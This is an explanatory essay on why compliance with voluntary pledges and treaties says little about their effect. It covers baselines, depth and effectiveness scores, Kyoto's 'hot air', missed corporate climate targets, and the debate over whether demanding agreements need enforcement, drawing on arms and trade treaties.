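# Low-commitment agreements and the credibility of voluntary pledges

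## What a voluntary pledge is, and why compliance alone says little

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires the actor to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Governments pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions, manufacturers pledge to phase out a chemical, and since 2023 AI companies have made pledges about safety. They often report later that they kept their pledges, and often they are right. It is much harder to find out whether a pledge improved anything, because actors can easily keep a promise to do what they were going to do anyway.

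### The problem that pledges address

Many pledges concern a harm that actors do to one another and would all like to reduce. Suppose two paper mills share a lake and both need clean water. Treating its waste costs a mill 3 million dollars a year and makes the water cleaner, which is worth 2 million a year to each mill. If both treat their waste, each gains 4 million and spends 3 million, for a net gain of 1 million. If neither does, neither gains nor loses. A mill that treats its waste alone loses 1 million, while its neighbour gains 2 million and spends nothing.

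| Yearly result, in millions of dollars | Mill B treats its waste | Mill B dumps its waste |
|---|---|---|
| **Mill A treats its waste** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **Mill A dumps its waste** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If mill B treats, mill A makes 2 million by dumping and 1 million by treating. If B dumps, A breaks even by dumping and loses 1 million by treating. A therefore makes more by dumping whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both dump and break even, though each would have made 1 million if both had treated.

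Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting alone, R the "reward" when both cooperate, P the "punishment" when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The mills' payoffs fit this pattern, since 2 > 1 > 0 > −1. Only the order matters, so the mills would still face the dilemma if treatment became somewhat cheaper or more expensive.

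People do not always play the game as badly as the table suggests. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not defect in every round. Repetition lets each player reward or punish what the other did before, which is impossible in a single round.

Now suppose the two owners meet, and each announces that it will treat its waste. The announcements don't change the payoffs in the table, so B still makes more by dumping even if it believes A. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that first promise to match each other's emission cuts at some rate and then decide how much to cut. If both are free to drop the promise, the only stable outcome is the emissions they would have had without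 it. A pledge made in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs consequences for breaking it, such as customers leaving or a neighbour going back to dumping.

In other agreements, the parties have no such temptation. Barges from the two mills have to pass each other in a narrow channel, and the owners agree that everyone keeps to the right. This is a coordination problem, because nobody gains by steering left into oncoming barges while the others keep right. The owners may quarrel beforehand about which side to choose (one of them may have a dock on the left bank), but once they have agreed, neither has a reason to break the agreement.

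The political scientist Arthur Stein drew the same contrast between kinds of international agreement in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). He described coordination as self-enforcing in the strict sense that whoever breaks the rule is immediately worse off because of the breach itself, however the others respond. He used "collaboration" for agreements that have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, and argued that these require some way to watch for cheating and ensure that everyone complies.

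A perfect compliance record can therefore mean very different things. The barge owners may keep to the right for fifty years without an inspector, but this would not show that they would treat their waste without one.

### Pledges, contracts, treaties and regulations

A pledge differs from a contract or a regulation in who writes the obligation and what can happen after a breach. In a contract, the parties exchange promises, and each can take the other to court. A regulation binds a firm whether or not the firm agrees with it, and the state can penalise firms that break it.

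A treaty stands somewhere between a contract and a pledge. States enter it by consent, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then binds them to perform it in good faith. But a legal obligation does not itself provide a way to compel performance. Simmons (1998) observed in *Compliance with International Agreements* that political scientists found compliance puzzling because governments keep agreements that can go against their short-term interests and that no central authority is likely to enforce.

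An organization that makes a voluntary pledge writes the promise itself, alone or with others, and can usually rewrite or withdraw it without breaking any law. Other laws may still apply to some of what it does. If a mill tells its customers that it treats its waste when it does not, a court may punish it for deceiving them, but breaking the pledge is not itself an offence.

Much of the research on undemanding promises concerns treaties, but *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives a reason to think that some of its lessons also apply to company pledges. Within a country, a majority can impose a statute on a minority that opposed it, and regulators expect some disobedience. Treaties need the consent of the states that must obey them, so those states also decide what compliance requires and can set a standard they will easily meet. A firm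 that writes its own pledge has even more freedom, because it doesn't have to bargain with anyone. The evidence from treaties therefore probably understates how easily firms can set themselves undemanding standards. It is a less reliable guide to whether a pledge changes behaviour, because treaties, unlike voluntary pledges, have the force of law.

### The basic terms, applied to one mill

Mill A discharges 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. It promises to cut this to 90 tonnes within four years, and it does so on time.

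*Compliance* is the match between what an actor does and what it promised. The mill has complied in full, but compliance is usually harder to judge. Simmons starts from a 1979 definition by the political scientist Oran Young, under which a violation occurs when behaviour "departs significantly" from what the rule prescribes. Whether a departure is significant is largely a matter of judgement, so it is unclear whether 91 tonnes would count as a breach. Had the mill promised only to "work towards" 90 tonnes, it would be hard to name any figure that broke the promise. Simmons adds that negotiators often word agreements to permit several readings, that actors are often ambiguous on purpose, and that some try in good faith and still fall short. Compliance rates are also unreliable, because calculating one requires counting all the occasions on which the actor could have broken the rule, and nobody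 knows that number.

Compliance also does not show what caused it, as Raustiala stresses. If demand for paper collapses and the mill halves its output, it will meet its target without having taken any steps to reduce its waste.

The *baseline* is what the actor would have done without the agreement. Nobody can observe it, so it has to be estimated. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suggested two rough methods for treaties. The first uses the situation on the day of signing, and the second extends the trend of the years before. Suppose the mill has been gradually replacing old machines, and its discharge has been falling by 2 tonnes a year. After four years, the first method gives a baseline of 100 tonnes and the second gives 92.

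*Depth* is how far a promise requires an actor to depart from the baseline. The mill's promise has a depth of 10 tonnes on the first estimate and only 2 tonnes on the second. The second is surely nearer the truth, since the old machines were going anyway, though the first makes the mill look better. Downs and colleagues would ideally measure depth against what perfect cooperation could achieve in a field. They use the departure from the baseline instead because an ideal treaty is hard to specify, and they admit that both measures are crude. Their measure can also be unfair, because even a good agreement will look shallow where there was never much to gain from cooperating.

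*Ambition* is how far a target goes towards what the problem requires. If the fish in the lake will recover only when the mill discharges no more than 40 tonnes a year, the discharge has to fall by 60 tonnes, and the mill has promised 10 of them. Ambition and depth need not go together. A mill that is about to double its production may have to work hard to stay at 100 tonnes. Its promise to do so would be deep but not ambitious, because the discharge would still be 60 tonnes too high for the fish to recover.

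*Effectiveness* is how much of the possible improvement over the baseline an agreement achieves. If the baseline is 92 tonnes and the best the mill could do is 40, the possible improvement is 52 tonnes. The mill has achieved 2 of those, so the pledge has been about 4 per cent effective. This assumes that the pledge caused the improvement, rather than, for instance, a rise in the price of the chemicals that end up in the waste. Raustiala prefers a more modest definition, on which a rule is effective to the degree that it leads to observable, desired changes in behaviour. He prefers it because so many other things influence whether the underlying problem goes away that analysts often cannot separate their effects. His measure does not require knowing the best possible result, but it still requires a baseline.

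Suppose instead that the mill had promised to come down to 50 tonnes but only reached 65. Newspapers would report a broken promise, but the lake would be receiving 27 tonnes less than the baseline, roughly half of the possible improvement. If the pledge caused that reduction, it would have done far more good than the one the mill kept. Raustiala compares this to the speed limit, which most drivers exceed while still driving more slowly than they otherwise might.

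*Enforcement* is any penalty that someone imposes on an actor for breaking its promise. That someone may be a court, another signatory, a customer or the actor's own staff. For the mill, enforcement might mean that a publisher cancels an order, engineers resign, or mill B starts dumping again. This definition is broad, but Downs and colleagues also count unilateral trade measures and linkage to other disputes as enforcement, alongside formal procedures and domestic law. They suspect that decentralised schemes may well work best between states.

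### The school orchestra

By the mid-1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes had reported that states generally kept their treaties even though they were rarely punished for breaking them. These scholars concluded that enforcement mattered little. They blamed violations on vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control, and they recommended help and discussion over sanctions. Downs and colleagues thought the facts were broadly right but did not reliably support the conclusion, and they used an invented story about a school board to explain why.

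A music teacher publishes an article claiming that budget cuts are ruining school orchestras. A school board member who has pushed for such cuts suspects that he is protecting his own trade and decides to check. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in another district that has cut nothing. She counts the mistakes at each concert and finds few in either district, and about the same number in both. She concludes that rehearsals do nothing for an orchestra and only make money for music teachers.

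She has not considered the programme. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can avoid embarrassing itself by playing easier pieces, perhaps Haydn where it used to play Mahler or Stravinsky. Until she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can learn next to nothing about the effect of the cuts from her count of mistakes.

In the analogy, mistakes stand for violations, rehearsals for enforcement, and the difficulty of the piece for the depth of a treaty. Governments choose which treaties to make from an unlimited number of possible ones, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken repeatedly. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states would honour almost any agreement without fear of punishment, or that they sign only the agreements that need no punishment to hold. Counting violations more carefully will not distinguish between these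 explanations, because the rate is the same under both.

The story shows that an inference fails, but it does not show that real treaties demand little, and Downs and colleagues do not claim that it does. They concede that their argument would lose its force if prisoner's dilemmas were much rarer in international regulation than game theorists assume, because coordination hardly needs enforcement, however deep the agreement. Their further claim, that demanding agreements need stronger enforcement, has to rest on evidence about actual agreements, because no one can settle the question by inspecting what governments really want.

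Compliance with a voluntary pledge is even harder to interpret than the board member's count of mistakes, because she at least sat in the hall and did the counting herself. A company that makes a pledge chooses what to promise, and in many cases it also counts its own violations and publishes the total.

Anyone deciding how much weight to give a pledge must therefore ask more than whether the actor kept it. Why do actors sign promises that demand so little? Does signing change what they do, or did those who signed already differ from those who didn't? And what makes a promise credible, meaning that an informed outsider would expect the actor to keep it even after doing so becomes burdensome?

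## How full compliance can go with little improvement

Mill A's pledge was about 4 per cent effective, because it achieved 2 of a possible 52 tonnes of improvement. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, developed a score of this kind for international agreements. For emissions, the formula is:

Effectiveness = (no-agreement outcome − actual outcome) ÷ (no-agreement outcome − best collective outcome)

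The score is 0 if the agreement changed nothing, and 1 if the parties did as much as they would have under a perfect agreement. Helm and Sprinz calculate it from percentage reductions rather than emission levels, but the ratio is the same.

Suppose that a group of countries emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and promises to cut this to 90. It does so on time, so compliance is complete. But a switch to cleaner fuels already under way would have brought emissions down to 92 without the agreement, and the lowest level the countries could have reached together was 60. The agreement achieved 2 of a possible 32 units of improvement, a score of about 6 per cent.

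Now suppose that cleaner fuels would have brought emissions down only to 98. The promise and the measured result are the same as before, but the agreement has now achieved 8 of a possible 38 units, or about 21 per cent. In every row of the table below, the group promised 90 and delivered 90.

| Estimated emissions without the agreement | Improvement | Possible improvement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
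| 100 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 98 | 8 | 38 | 21% |
| 92 | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| 90 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

An interested party will want evaluators to assume a higher baseline and a less ambitious best outcome, because both raise the score. The score equals 1 − (actual − best) ÷ (baseline − best), which in the first example is 1 − 30/32, or 6 per cent. The baseline appears only in the denominator, so raising it raises the score whenever the parties have fallen short of the best outcome. If evaluators accept that the countries could never have got below 80, the score in that example becomes 2/12, or 17 per cent.

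### Two treaties on acid rain

Helm and Sprinz applied the score to two European agreements. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its parties to limit nitrogen oxide emissions to their 1987 level by the end of 1994.

For the best collective outcome, they could have used the treaties' own targets. They decided against it because the parties choose those targets and may choose easy ones. They also had doubts about using the level of pollution below which nature suffers no significant harm, since getting there may cost more than it is worth. (A worldwide defence against asteroids would be a good thing too, they remark, but prohibitively expensive.)

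In economic reasoning, a country acting alone cuts its emissions until removing one more tonne would cost it as much as the damage it would itself avoid. In the best collective outcome, it keeps cutting until one more tonne would cost as much as the damage avoided in all countries. Similarly, a paper mill would treat more of its waste if it took account of its neighbour's clean water as well as its own.

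The baselines came from interviews. For sulphur, teams in ten countries asked at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities what would have happened without the agreement. One specialist with long experience of the treaties answered the same questions for the whole region. Where the two sources differed, Helm and Sprinz averaged them. For nitrogen oxides they had only the specialist's estimates, so they advise more caution with those results.

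| Change across the region | Sulphur, 1980–1993 | Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cut without the agreement | 41% | 11% |
| Actual cut | 49% | 14% |
| Best collective cut | 62% | 21% |
| Effectiveness score | 0.39 | 0.31 |

These figures cover both signatories and non-signatories. The actual cut was 49 per cent, well above the target of 30, but the experts thought that 41 points of it would have happened without the agreement. They credited the agreement with the other 8 points, so the sulphur regime was far from useless. Its score has little to do with how far the region exceeded the target.

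Bulgaria cut its sulphur emissions by 31 per cent and Hungary by 54 per cent, so both met the protocol's target. The experts estimated that without the protocol Bulgaria would have cut 30 per cent and Hungary 32. The best collective outcome required cuts of 73 per cent in Bulgaria and 67 per cent in Hungary. Hungary's score is 0.62 and Bulgaria's is 0.01 (the published percentages are rounded), although a check against the target alone would rate both countries as compliant.

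When the baseline and the best outcome are close together, a small error can change the score greatly. Italy's nitrogen oxide emissions would have risen by 8 per cent without the agreement and by 7 per cent in the best collective outcome, so an error of one percentage point in measuring actual emissions would move the score by 1.41, which is more than the whole scale. Helm and Sprinz found that most countries' scores were much less sensitive to such errors. But they calculated the best outcome from the experts' baseline, so any mistake in that baseline affects both ends of the scale. They thought better baselines were probably the most pressing need for studies of this kind.

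### Estimating a baseline, and bending it

Downs and colleagues' two rough baselines for treaties, the situation at signing and the earlier trend, remain the easiest to calculate. People can usually measure the situation at signing. In the example above it is 100, which gives a score of 25 per cent because the score includes the effect of the cleaner fuels as well as that of the agreement. A party that expects negotiations can also raise this baseline by postponing a planned cut until after signing.

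Extending the earlier trend removes this advantage if the trend was steady, but it fails when circumstances change. Helm and Sprinz considered using a statistical model that economists had fitted to Europe's sulphur emissions from 1980 to 1985. They judged it only a very rough guide to later years, partly because the political upheaval in Eastern Europe broke the pattern. Whoever draws the trend line can also choose years that make the agreement look effective. A line that starts at the bottom of a recession will slope upwards, so ordinary recovery can be presented as a rising trend that the agreement then halted.

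A model can account for changes that a straight-line projection misses. It calculates future emissions from forecasts of population, economic growth, fuel prices and technology, and a government can skew any of these to raise its baseline. For example, it can forecast faster economic growth than it expects, which gives it a higher baseline without misreporting any emissions. Helm and Sprinz suggest correcting such scenarios afterwards with the growth that actually occurred. That would correct inflated growth forecasts, but it would not establish how quickly technology would have improved without the agreement.

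Researchers can also track similar actors outside the agreement. Often no single outsider is similar enough, so they construct a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of outsiders whose past closely matches that of the actor under study. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023) used this method to study projects that protect tropical forest and sell carbon credits for the trees they save. For each project, the researchers combined other areas into a mix that had lost forest at nearly the same rate before the project began. One of their main difficulties was finding areas that could have become projects but had not.

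An evaluator with a stake in the result could choose comparison areas under heavier threat from loggers, which would make an ordinary project appear to have saved more forest than it did. An agreement can also affect non-members. If it causes a factory to move from a member country to a non-member, emissions fall in the first and rise in the second, so comparing the two exaggerates what the agreement achieved.

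Each of these manipulations works even when the measurements are accurate, so auditing the emissions data would not expose it. A better safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the result set the estimation method before the results are known.

### The Kyoto Protocol's perfect record

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Most limits were percentages of the country's 1990 emissions. Each country received one allowance for every tonne within its limit, and afterwards had to hand in one allowance or credit for every tonne it had emitted. A country that had emitted more than its limit could buy spare allowances from other countries or credits from projects in countries without a limit.

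Thirty-six countries took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol. Using the final data, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that only nine of them had emitted more than their targets allowed, and that all 36 complied once trading was counted. The publisher's announcement, *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), listed the nine as Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the average annual emissions that the protocol capped. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their joint limit.

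Much of this surplus came from the fall in emissions when the Eastern Bloc's economies collapsed, before the treaty existed. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that by 1997 these countries were emitting 2.2 billion tonnes a year less than in their base years. Because their limits were set relative to those base years, they received allowances for emissions that had disappeared before anyone signed the treaty. Critics called these allowances "hot air".

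The negotiators knew about the hot air and expected the United States to buy much of it. The 36 countries' joint target was a 4 per cent cut. Morel and Shishlov estimated that the target would have been a 22.5 per cent cut without the hot air.

The group would have stayed within its limit even without these allowances, because its total surplus of 2.4 billion tonnes was larger than the hot air. Shishlov and colleagues also examined two other possible explanations for its compliance. Special accounting rules for forests and other land had improved the result by 0.4 billion tonnes a year, and the absence of the United States and Canada by a net 1 billion. Correcting for either factor alone would still have left the group within its limit.

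The group's margin on its own was thin. In an earlier analysis using provisional data, Morel and Shishlov removed the hot air and also left out forests and land use. The group then fell 32 million tonnes short, a tiny amount that the land-use rules would have covered. When they removed the hot air and added the United States and Canada, the shortfall grew to about 1.2 billion tonnes a year.

The United States and Canada do not appear in the Kyoto Protocol's compliance record because the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Both emitted more than their original targets. The countries that had accepted targets, including these two, produced 39 per cent of the world's emissions in 2010, but the 36 that remained produced only 24 per cent. The compliance rate of 100 per cent covers only those 36, so it leaves out the treaty's largest failure, which was losing some of the countries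 that needed to cut emissions the most.

Even with the United States and Canada included, the protocol required little of the group as a whole. Morel and Shishlov found that the original signatories, taken together, had already met their joint target in 1997, so it required no further cut in their combined emissions. The group still had to keep its emissions from growing again, and some countries had much harder targets than others.

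Even when the hot air is excluded, compliance also does not explain why the western participants' emissions fell. Morel and Shishlov attributed the fall partly to a switch from oil to gas, cleaner industry and an economy in which nearly all growth came from services. The financial crisis also contributed, as developed countries' emissions dropped by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009. Some production had moved abroad. If the carbon dioxide released in making goods is counted in the country that consumes them, the western participants' emissions rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011. Morel and Shishlov did not try to estimate how much of the change in domestic emissions was due to the protocol.

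Economists who have estimated the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions disagree. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, built synthetic controls for the major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence that the targets had reduced their carbon dioxide emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a generalised version of the method to estimate what industrialised countries would have emitted without the treaty. She estimated that the protocol reduced ratifying countries' emissions by about 7 per cent, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*.

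The two results may be compatible, because a reduction of a few per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a single country but can show up in an average over many. Almer and Winkler also warn that problems with comparing whole countries could invalidate findings from more traditional statistical methods.

Kyoto probably reduced some countries' emissions, though the size of the effect is uncertain. According to Morel and Shishlov's provisional figures, the 36 participants' emissions had fallen by 24 per cent since their base years. Even Maamoun's favourable estimate of Kyoto's effect is far smaller than that.

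### Base years and vague promises

The hot air came from a base year that suited some of the parties, and other agreements have given countries even more freedom to choose one. Helm and Sprinz report that, alongside the Sofia Protocol, eleven countries promised to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by about 30 per cent by 1998, and each could measure the cut from any year between 1980 and 1986. Suppose a country emitted 120 units in 1980 and 100 in 1986. It would have to reach 70 units if it chose 1986 as its base year, but only 84 if it chose 1980, and it would have made 20 of the required 36 units of cuts before it promised anything.

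Parties can also change which emissions count in the base year. One of Kyoto's land-use rules let countries add emissions from forest clearing and other land-use changes to their starting figure if those changes had released more carbon than they absorbed in 1990. Morel and Shishlov found that this raised Australia's base-year emissions by 31.6 per cent. On their provisional data, Australia was one of four countries that met their targets only because of the land-use rules.

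Iceland obtained a different concession, which let it leave carbon dioxide from large new industrial projects out of its total. It left out about 14 per cent of its emissions, but was still among the nine countries over their targets in the final data.

The deliberately loose wording that Simmons described also appears in the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Helm and Sprinz observe that such a goal is easy for everyone to accept.

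Company promises to reach "net zero" have a similar problem. A company can approach net zero by cutting its own emissions or by paying others to absorb or avoid emissions, and many targets do not specify how much the company will rely on each. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) warns that this blurs the line between cutting emissions and trying to compensate for them. If the company buys credits for protecting a forest, its compliance also depends on an estimate of how much forest would have been lost without the project.

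### What became of companies' 2020 targets

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, January 2025) traced the outcomes for 1,041 companies that had set themselves climate targets ending in 2020. It found that 633 companies had met their targets, 88 had missed them and 320 had "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no information about the outcome in 2020 or later.

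Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the companies whose targets disappeared. Its financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

Companies also said little about the targets they had missed. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that they had not fully reached their target, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about its failure, while the researchers found 12 about targets that companies had met.

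Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and in all three the company had already admitted the failure in its own report. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

Lu and colleagues also found that companies that missed a target faced no significant penalty in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favourably.

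Meeting a target is also not necessarily evidence of effort, especially in 2020, when the pandemic cut travel and industrial production around the world. The study shows what companies reported about their targets but does not estimate what their emissions would have been if they had set none.

The disappearances alone make the compliance rate hard to state. Of the 1,041 companies that set a target, 721 reported an outcome, and 88 per cent of those had met their target. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 61 per cent, if none of the 320 missing companies met their targets, to 92 per cent, if all of them did. Anyone who counts only the reported outcomes will get 88 per cent and miss this range, because finding the missing companies requires a list of the promises as they stood before the deadline.

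## Why demanding agreements need stronger enforcement

The companies that missed their 2020 climate targets faced no significant consequences. Treaty scholars have debated since the early 1990s whether such consequences are necessary. One camp, which its critics named the managerial school, thinks states usually mean to keep their agreements and need help more than threats. The enforcement school thinks this is true only of agreements that demand little.

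### The case for help rather than punishment

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave reasons for assuming that states generally keep their treaties rather than that they cheat whenever it benefits them. They treated both views as working assumptions. They did not claim to have measured how often states comply, and they doubted that anyone could.

Governments consult extensively at home before they sign a treaty, so they are unlikely to sign one their own departments cannot accept. For the negotiations on the ozone layer, the United States had a special group of senior officials working under a council that included nine Cabinet secretaries. Officials may also find a breach embarrassing. Chayes and Chayes cite an observation that many of the diplomats at early meetings of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, had helped to write its rules and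 would have been personally embarrassed to break them. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment had raised a serious question of whether to comply.

On the managerial view, the breaches that do occur often come from vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances rather than a decision to cheat. For example, punishing a country that has too few factory inspectors will not give it more inspectors.

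Punishment can also do harm, as Downs and colleagues acknowledge in summarising the managerial view. If countries respond to one country's overfishing by overfishing too, they hurt every country that kept its word and may not hurt the offender enough to change its behaviour. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak countries, so the practice looks unfair. Retaliation over a minor breach can also set off a long series of retaliations. Managerial scholars therefore recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and above all transparency, because a state has less to gain from a breach it expects others to discover.

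Chayes and Chayes ask for an acceptable level of compliance, not necessarily a perfect one, given what the treaty is meant to protect. They also recognize that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. They note that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### What makes cheating unprofitable

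Downs and colleagues replied that governments choose their treaties, as the school orchestras chose their music. If demanding treaties would collapse without punishment, and governments cannot or will not punish violations, they will sign undemanding treaties and comply with them.

This argument depends on the claim that demanding treaties are more tempting to break. In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor that cheats gains until the others respond, and loses while they punish it. If they punish it by withdrawing their own cooperation for T periods, cheating does not pay as long as

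G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

G is the gain from cheating for one period, and L is what the cheat loses in each period of punishment. The discount factor, δ, is the weight given today to a loss one period from now. If δ is 0.95 and a period is one year, losing a dollar next year is as bad as losing 95 cents now.

Each of the two paper mills on the lake makes 1 million dollars a year when both treat their waste. A mill that dumps while its neighbour treats makes 2 million, so the gain from cheating, G, is 1 million. If both dump, neither makes anything, so the yearly loss from retaliation, L, is also 1 million. One year of retaliation costs a mill that cheats 0.95 million in today's money, which is less than it gained. Retaliation has to last two years, at a cost of 1.85 million, to deter cheating.

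Now suppose the mills consider a more thorough treatment, which costs a mill 10 million a year and makes the water cleaner by an amount worth 6 million to each of them. If both treat, each makes 2 million. A mill that dumps alone makes 6 million, a gain of 4 million from cheating. The benefit of cooperation has doubled, but the gain from cheating has quadrupled, and the loss from two years of retaliation no longer outweighs it. The table continues this pattern, with both amounts in millions of dollars.

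| Yearly benefit of cooperation to each mill | Gain from one year of cheating | Years of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 |
| 15 | 225 | 31 |
| 20 | 400 | No length is enough |

Because distant losses count for little, a mill that cheats loses the equivalent of only 19 times the yearly benefit, even if the other mill retaliates forever. If a mill can gain more than that by cheating, the two cannot sustain an agreement by threatening to dump, although both would be better off with one.

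Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent and consider cutting it by the same proportion, using a discount factor of 0.95. A threat of two periods of punishment was enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent punishment could sustain a cut of no more than 37.19 per cent.

A small cut is easy to sustain because a country loses almost nothing by moving slightly below its preferred tariff, and so has little to gain by cheating. Each further cut hurts it more than the one before. In the approximation in Downs and colleagues' appendix, the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, while the benefit of the treaty rises more slowly. The figure of 37.19 per cent depends on the preferences they assumed and is not an estimate for any real country. The general result, that deeper cuts need heavier punishment, depends much less on those assumptions.

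To deter cheating, a punishment must take away at least as much as the violator gained, which may be more or less than the harm it did. A fair punishment, one proportionate to the harm, can therefore be too weak to deter. Downs (1998) pointed out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a threat that works leaves nothing to punish. So the rarity of sanctions is poor evidence that they are irrelevant.

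Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, adds the chance of detection to a similar model and finds that better monitoring allows deeper cuts. If each breach at the lake has only an even chance of discovery, the mills need three years of retaliation instead of two to maintain the original treatment. The largest benefit they can sustain under the pattern in the table falls from 19 million a year to 9.5 million. But in these models discovery deters only because punishment may follow, so a mill will keep dumping even when everyone can see it if nobody responds.

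Some of the dispute is about what counts as enforcement. Downs observed that lawyers tend to look for penalties in the text of a treaty, while political economists define enforcement more broadly. If publicity drives away a polluter's customers, a managerial scholar may credit transparency, while an enforcement scholar will say that the customers punished the polluter.

### Arms treaties

If the enforcement school is right, treaties without penalties should either demand little or be broken often. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union largely fit this prediction. According to Downs and colleagues, the interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Both sides could still add submarine-launched missiles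 and improve the weapons they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required fewer launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent and the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Two later treaties demanded much more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the two sides to eliminate their intermediate- and shorter-range land-based missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. Neither treaty provided for enforcement, so both look like counterexamples.

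Downs and colleagues replied that the cuts may have been less deep than they appear, because the political system that had produced the Soviet arsenal was gone. They remarked that nobody would judge NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War. The point is reasonable for START, which the two governments signed in 1991, months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but weaker for the INF Treaty, which they signed in 1987. Also, if scholars may lower the baseline whenever an unenforced treaty turns out to be deep, no treaty can count against the theory. Downs and colleagues did concede that some deep agreements need little enforcement.

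The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the leading naval powers, is better evidence for them. They describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. (Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it only in 1937, after leaving the treaty.)

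Ambiguity explains some of the breaches. Japan had promised not to fortify certain Pacific islands, but the treaty did not define "fortification" or "naval base". Neither ambiguity nor inability to comply explains why these navies built cruisers a fifth larger than they had announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

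Downs doubted that ambiguity and lack of capacity were entirely innocent causes of breaches. If negotiators left a term vague because they could not agree on it, further talks may not settle it either. A government also partly chooses its own capacity, since it decides how many inspectors to hire. If others respond to every breach by offering money, governments may learn that breaches are not serious.

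### Trade rules with and without penalties

GATT's members often broke its rules. The United States limited sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and Canada restricted exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. These were wealthy countries with capable officials, and Downs and colleagues attributed most of the breaches to pressure from domestic industries that wanted protection. A government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and GATT authorised retaliation only once.

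Downs suggested that governments may have wanted weak penalties. They expected free trade to serve them well in most years, but also expected an occasional recession in which they would lose an election if they refused protection. A moderate penalty discouraged constant cheating while leaving each government free to cheat when it badly needed to. Unlike the managerial explanation for weak enforcement, this one assumes that governments planned for deliberate breaches.

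When trade rules became stricter, enforcement did too. The Uruguay Round of negotiations, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, removed many trade barriers and ended a losing government's power to veto a ruling. Rulings then took effect unless every member rejected them, and the winning government could retaliate if the loser neither changed its policy nor paid compensation. According to Downs, the negotiating history suggests that governments would not have accepted the stricter rules without the stronger penalties.

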